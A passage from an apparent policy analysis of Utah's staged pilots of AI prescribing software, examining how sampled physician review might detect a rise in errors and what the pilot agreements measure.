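The last stage therefore has to do more than confirm the first two. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The objection is not decisive, because sampling is a normal way to supervise a trusted trainee, but small samples can be slow to reveal a rise in errors. Suppose Nolla's system treats 400 patients a week, a physician reads 20 of the prescriptions, and an update raises the error rate to 1 per cent. Each week's sample would have an 18 per cent chance of containing an error.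 On average, it would take five or six weeks for one to appear, by which time about 22 patients would have received a wrong prescription. If the error rate rose to 5 per cent, the weekly chance would be 64 per cent.

According to a newsletter from the law firm Hooper Lundy, none of the incidents reported in Doctronic's pilot has posed more than a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. That is reassuring about the errors people noticed. Utah could learn more about unnoticed errors by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the software's choice, and by returning a system to the first stage after every major update. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure at each stage, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no score that the software must reach. The software moves to the next stage when it has treated enough patients.
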